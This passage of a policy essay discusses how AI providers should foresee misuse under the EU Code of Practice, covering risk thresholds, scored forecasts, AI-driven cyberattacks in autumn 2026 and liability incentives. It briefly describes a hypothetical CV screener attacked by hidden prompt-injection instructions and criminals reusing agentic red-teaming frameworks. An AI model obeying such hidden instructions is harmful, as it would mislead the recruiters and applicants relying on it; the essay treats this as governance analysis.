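Thresholds don't help with misuses that need little ability, since the recruiter can choose whom to dismiss with any program that produces a number. Thresholds also don't reveal kinds of harm for which the provider hasn't set one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared how eight AI companies' published safety frameworks dealt with unknown risks. Meta had the most specific process, which was to hold workshops with experts to identify new catastrophes or ways they might happen, then design assessments for them. Google DeepMind promised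 to keep considering whether other areas of severe risk existed. Anthropic's framework set out no steps for finding new kinds of risk before release, although the company ran red-teaming and bug bounty programmes that could reveal them. xAI's framework had no specific process either, and three Chinese companies had no public framework.

Even a widely known risk can lack a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood". Two months later, the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

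### Forecasts of the next risk tier

The Code also requires each signatory to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The signatory must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast goes into its safety framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before release and then share with the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days. The Office should therefore have a dated forecast before the model is released.

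The Office could later score the forecast. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two providers each reach the next hacking tier within a year. The provider that forecast a 20% chance of this scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The one that forecast a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

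A single forecast proves little, but if 5 to 15 providers each made one for each of the four mandatory risks, the Office would have 20 to 60. These forecasts would not be independent, because one general advance in AI could take several companies past several tiers in the same few months.

Scoring a forecast may also be impossible, because the Code allows a provider to give a time range instead of a probability. A range such as "between three months and five years" is unlikely to be wrong and hardly useful to anyone preparing for the next tier. Providers also influence the outcome, since they decide what to train and partly how to measure it. A forecast about a known tier also doesn't show whether the provider has overlooked another kind of misuse.

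The forecasts are still useful. If a company repeatedly reaches tiers years earlier than it forecast, it is probably underestimating how quickly new misuses will become possible, and the Office would have reason to demand larger safety margins.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks shows that an assessment can anticipate a kind of misuse and still be wrong about its scale. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Developers originally built these frameworks for red-teaming. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used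 in an attack on the European Commission in October.

Compared with human attackers, the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale. But the agency stressed that they exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agency titled its own post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026).

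A provider that listed "helps criminals exploit known software flaws" could correctly predict the kind of misuse but underestimate the number of attacks, and so accept a risk that was much too high. Its list could still score perfectly against later incidents despite this mistake, because one entry matches whether there are ten attacks or ten thousand.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. It also expected novice criminals to benefit. The attacks of autumn 2026 broadly fit this forecast, but it gave no figure for the increase, so nobody can tell whether the rise was larger than the agency expected.

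It did less well on automation, judging that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed by 2027. The attack on Hugging Face came close to that description, although no criminal was behind it. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25–35%, so one such event doesn't refute the forecast. The NCSC had also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which was sensible but too vague to check.

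The figures can also lag behind events. As of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a rise that had begun in September. A provider that waits for clear evidence of misuse before reassessing its model could lose two months in the same way.

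For the CV company, the equivalent would be a free website that adds hidden instructions to anyone's CV. The company had assumed that one applicant in a hundred would hide an instruction, which allowed for up to 58 successes per million applications. If the website raises that share to one in three, the same failure rate allows for more than 1,900, so the risk may be 33 times as high even though the misuse and the filter have not changed.

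The company can protect its assessment against this by writing down the assumption and the point at which it no longer holds. It might promise to reassess the risk if more than one CV in fifty contains hidden text. The Code similarly requires a Model Report to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification for release would stop being valid, and the provider must update the report if one of them occurs. For its most capable models, a signatory must generally send an updated report at least every six months anyway. A checker can verify that the company set a limit and counted the CVs, but not that it chose the right things to count, so a misuse without a limit can still grow unnoticed.

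### The incentive not to look

Anyone who records a misuse creates evidence that they knew about it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the position of the fuel tank in the Ford Pinto. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had revealed the danger. Without those tests, the injured passenger's lawyers would have had a weaker case that the company knew about it.

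Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same incentive in AI. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can usually fix it and avoid bad publicity. But if it finds a misuse it can't prevent by changing the model, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a product people can use for harm, so it would be better off not finding out.

The incentive is limited because courts can hold companies responsible for what they should have known, and a provider that did no assessment would breach Article 9. If the CV company leaves hidden text out of its assessment, a judge is unlikely to believe it had never heard of prompt injection. A blank file offers the most protection for misuses that are borderline foreseeable, such as the landlords', which only a serious search would find.

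The Code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure signatories, but it doesn't bind a court, and it concerns harm that has already occurred rather than misuses listed before release. Aviation offers stronger protection. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

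A law on AI could similarly prevent courts from treating an entry in the misuse list as sufficient proof of fault, while still letting them consider what the company did about the entry. This would make honest lists less risky for companies, but a dismissed employee might find it harder to prove that the company had known what recruiters would do.

Regulators can also rely less on the company by rewarding outsiders who find misuses. Once an outsider reports a misuse to the company, it can no longer choose to remain unaware of it. The Code lists bug bounties, which pay people for reporting problems, as an example of monitoring. It also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators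 who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The CV company could offer €2,000 to any recruiter, applicant or lawyer who describes a plausible misuse that is missing from its registered list. The hash would stop the company from adding the entry afterwards to avoid paying. A checker could count the reports and payments and see how long the company took to respond. But if nobody reports anything, she can't tell whether the list is good, the reward is too small or nobody has heard of the scheme. Bounty hunters also look for whatever pays best, which is often technical attacks.

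Better ways of searching for misuse can also help attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams to build more powerful attack tools, and cited the general view in cybersecurity that it is better for everyone to have such tools than for only attackers to have them. The NCSC found that criminals now use frameworks built for red-teaming. Defenders use them too, so the finding doesn't show that this view is wrong, but it is a reason to report a new misuse to the provider and the regulator before publishing a tool that automates it.

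### If the open-ended duty were dropped

A legislator might conclude that the law should require only what a checker can verify. The CV company would search for 240 hours, produce a clean final run, register its list, write a monitoring plan and offer a reward. It would then know before release that it had met every legal requirement, which is a real advantage for a small company.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines whether to regulate the most capable AI models through specific rules or broad principles. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly, encourage box-ticking and adapt less well to new situations than principles do. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules over time. This recommendation assumes, among other things, that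 regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If regulators can't judge those practices well either, the case for principles is weaker.

The drug Elixir Sulfanilamide shows what can go wrong when the law contains only specific rules. After the drug killed people, the American government could prosecute its manufacturer only for misbranding, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. No rule had required the company to find out whether the drug was poisonous.

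Suppose, similarly, that an engineer thinks of the landlords' misuse of the screener a week after the 240 hours end. Under the open-ended duty, the company has to assess that misuse because it is now plainly foreseeable. Under a law with only the search rule, the company could ignore her until the next search, and a court could later ask only whether it had followed the procedure. The company would also have less reason to hire people who find unusual misuses, since they would make a clean final run harder to achieve.

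The open-ended duty is therefore worth keeping even though nobody can verify that a company has fulfilled it, because a regulator can still show a breach with one good example. The narrower duties should also apply, and auditors should certify compliance only with those. In the CV company's case, an auditor can certify that six named people searched for 240 hours, listed 52 misuse types and found no new types in their last 200 findings, but she has no grounds to certify that the company assessed all foreseeable misuse.
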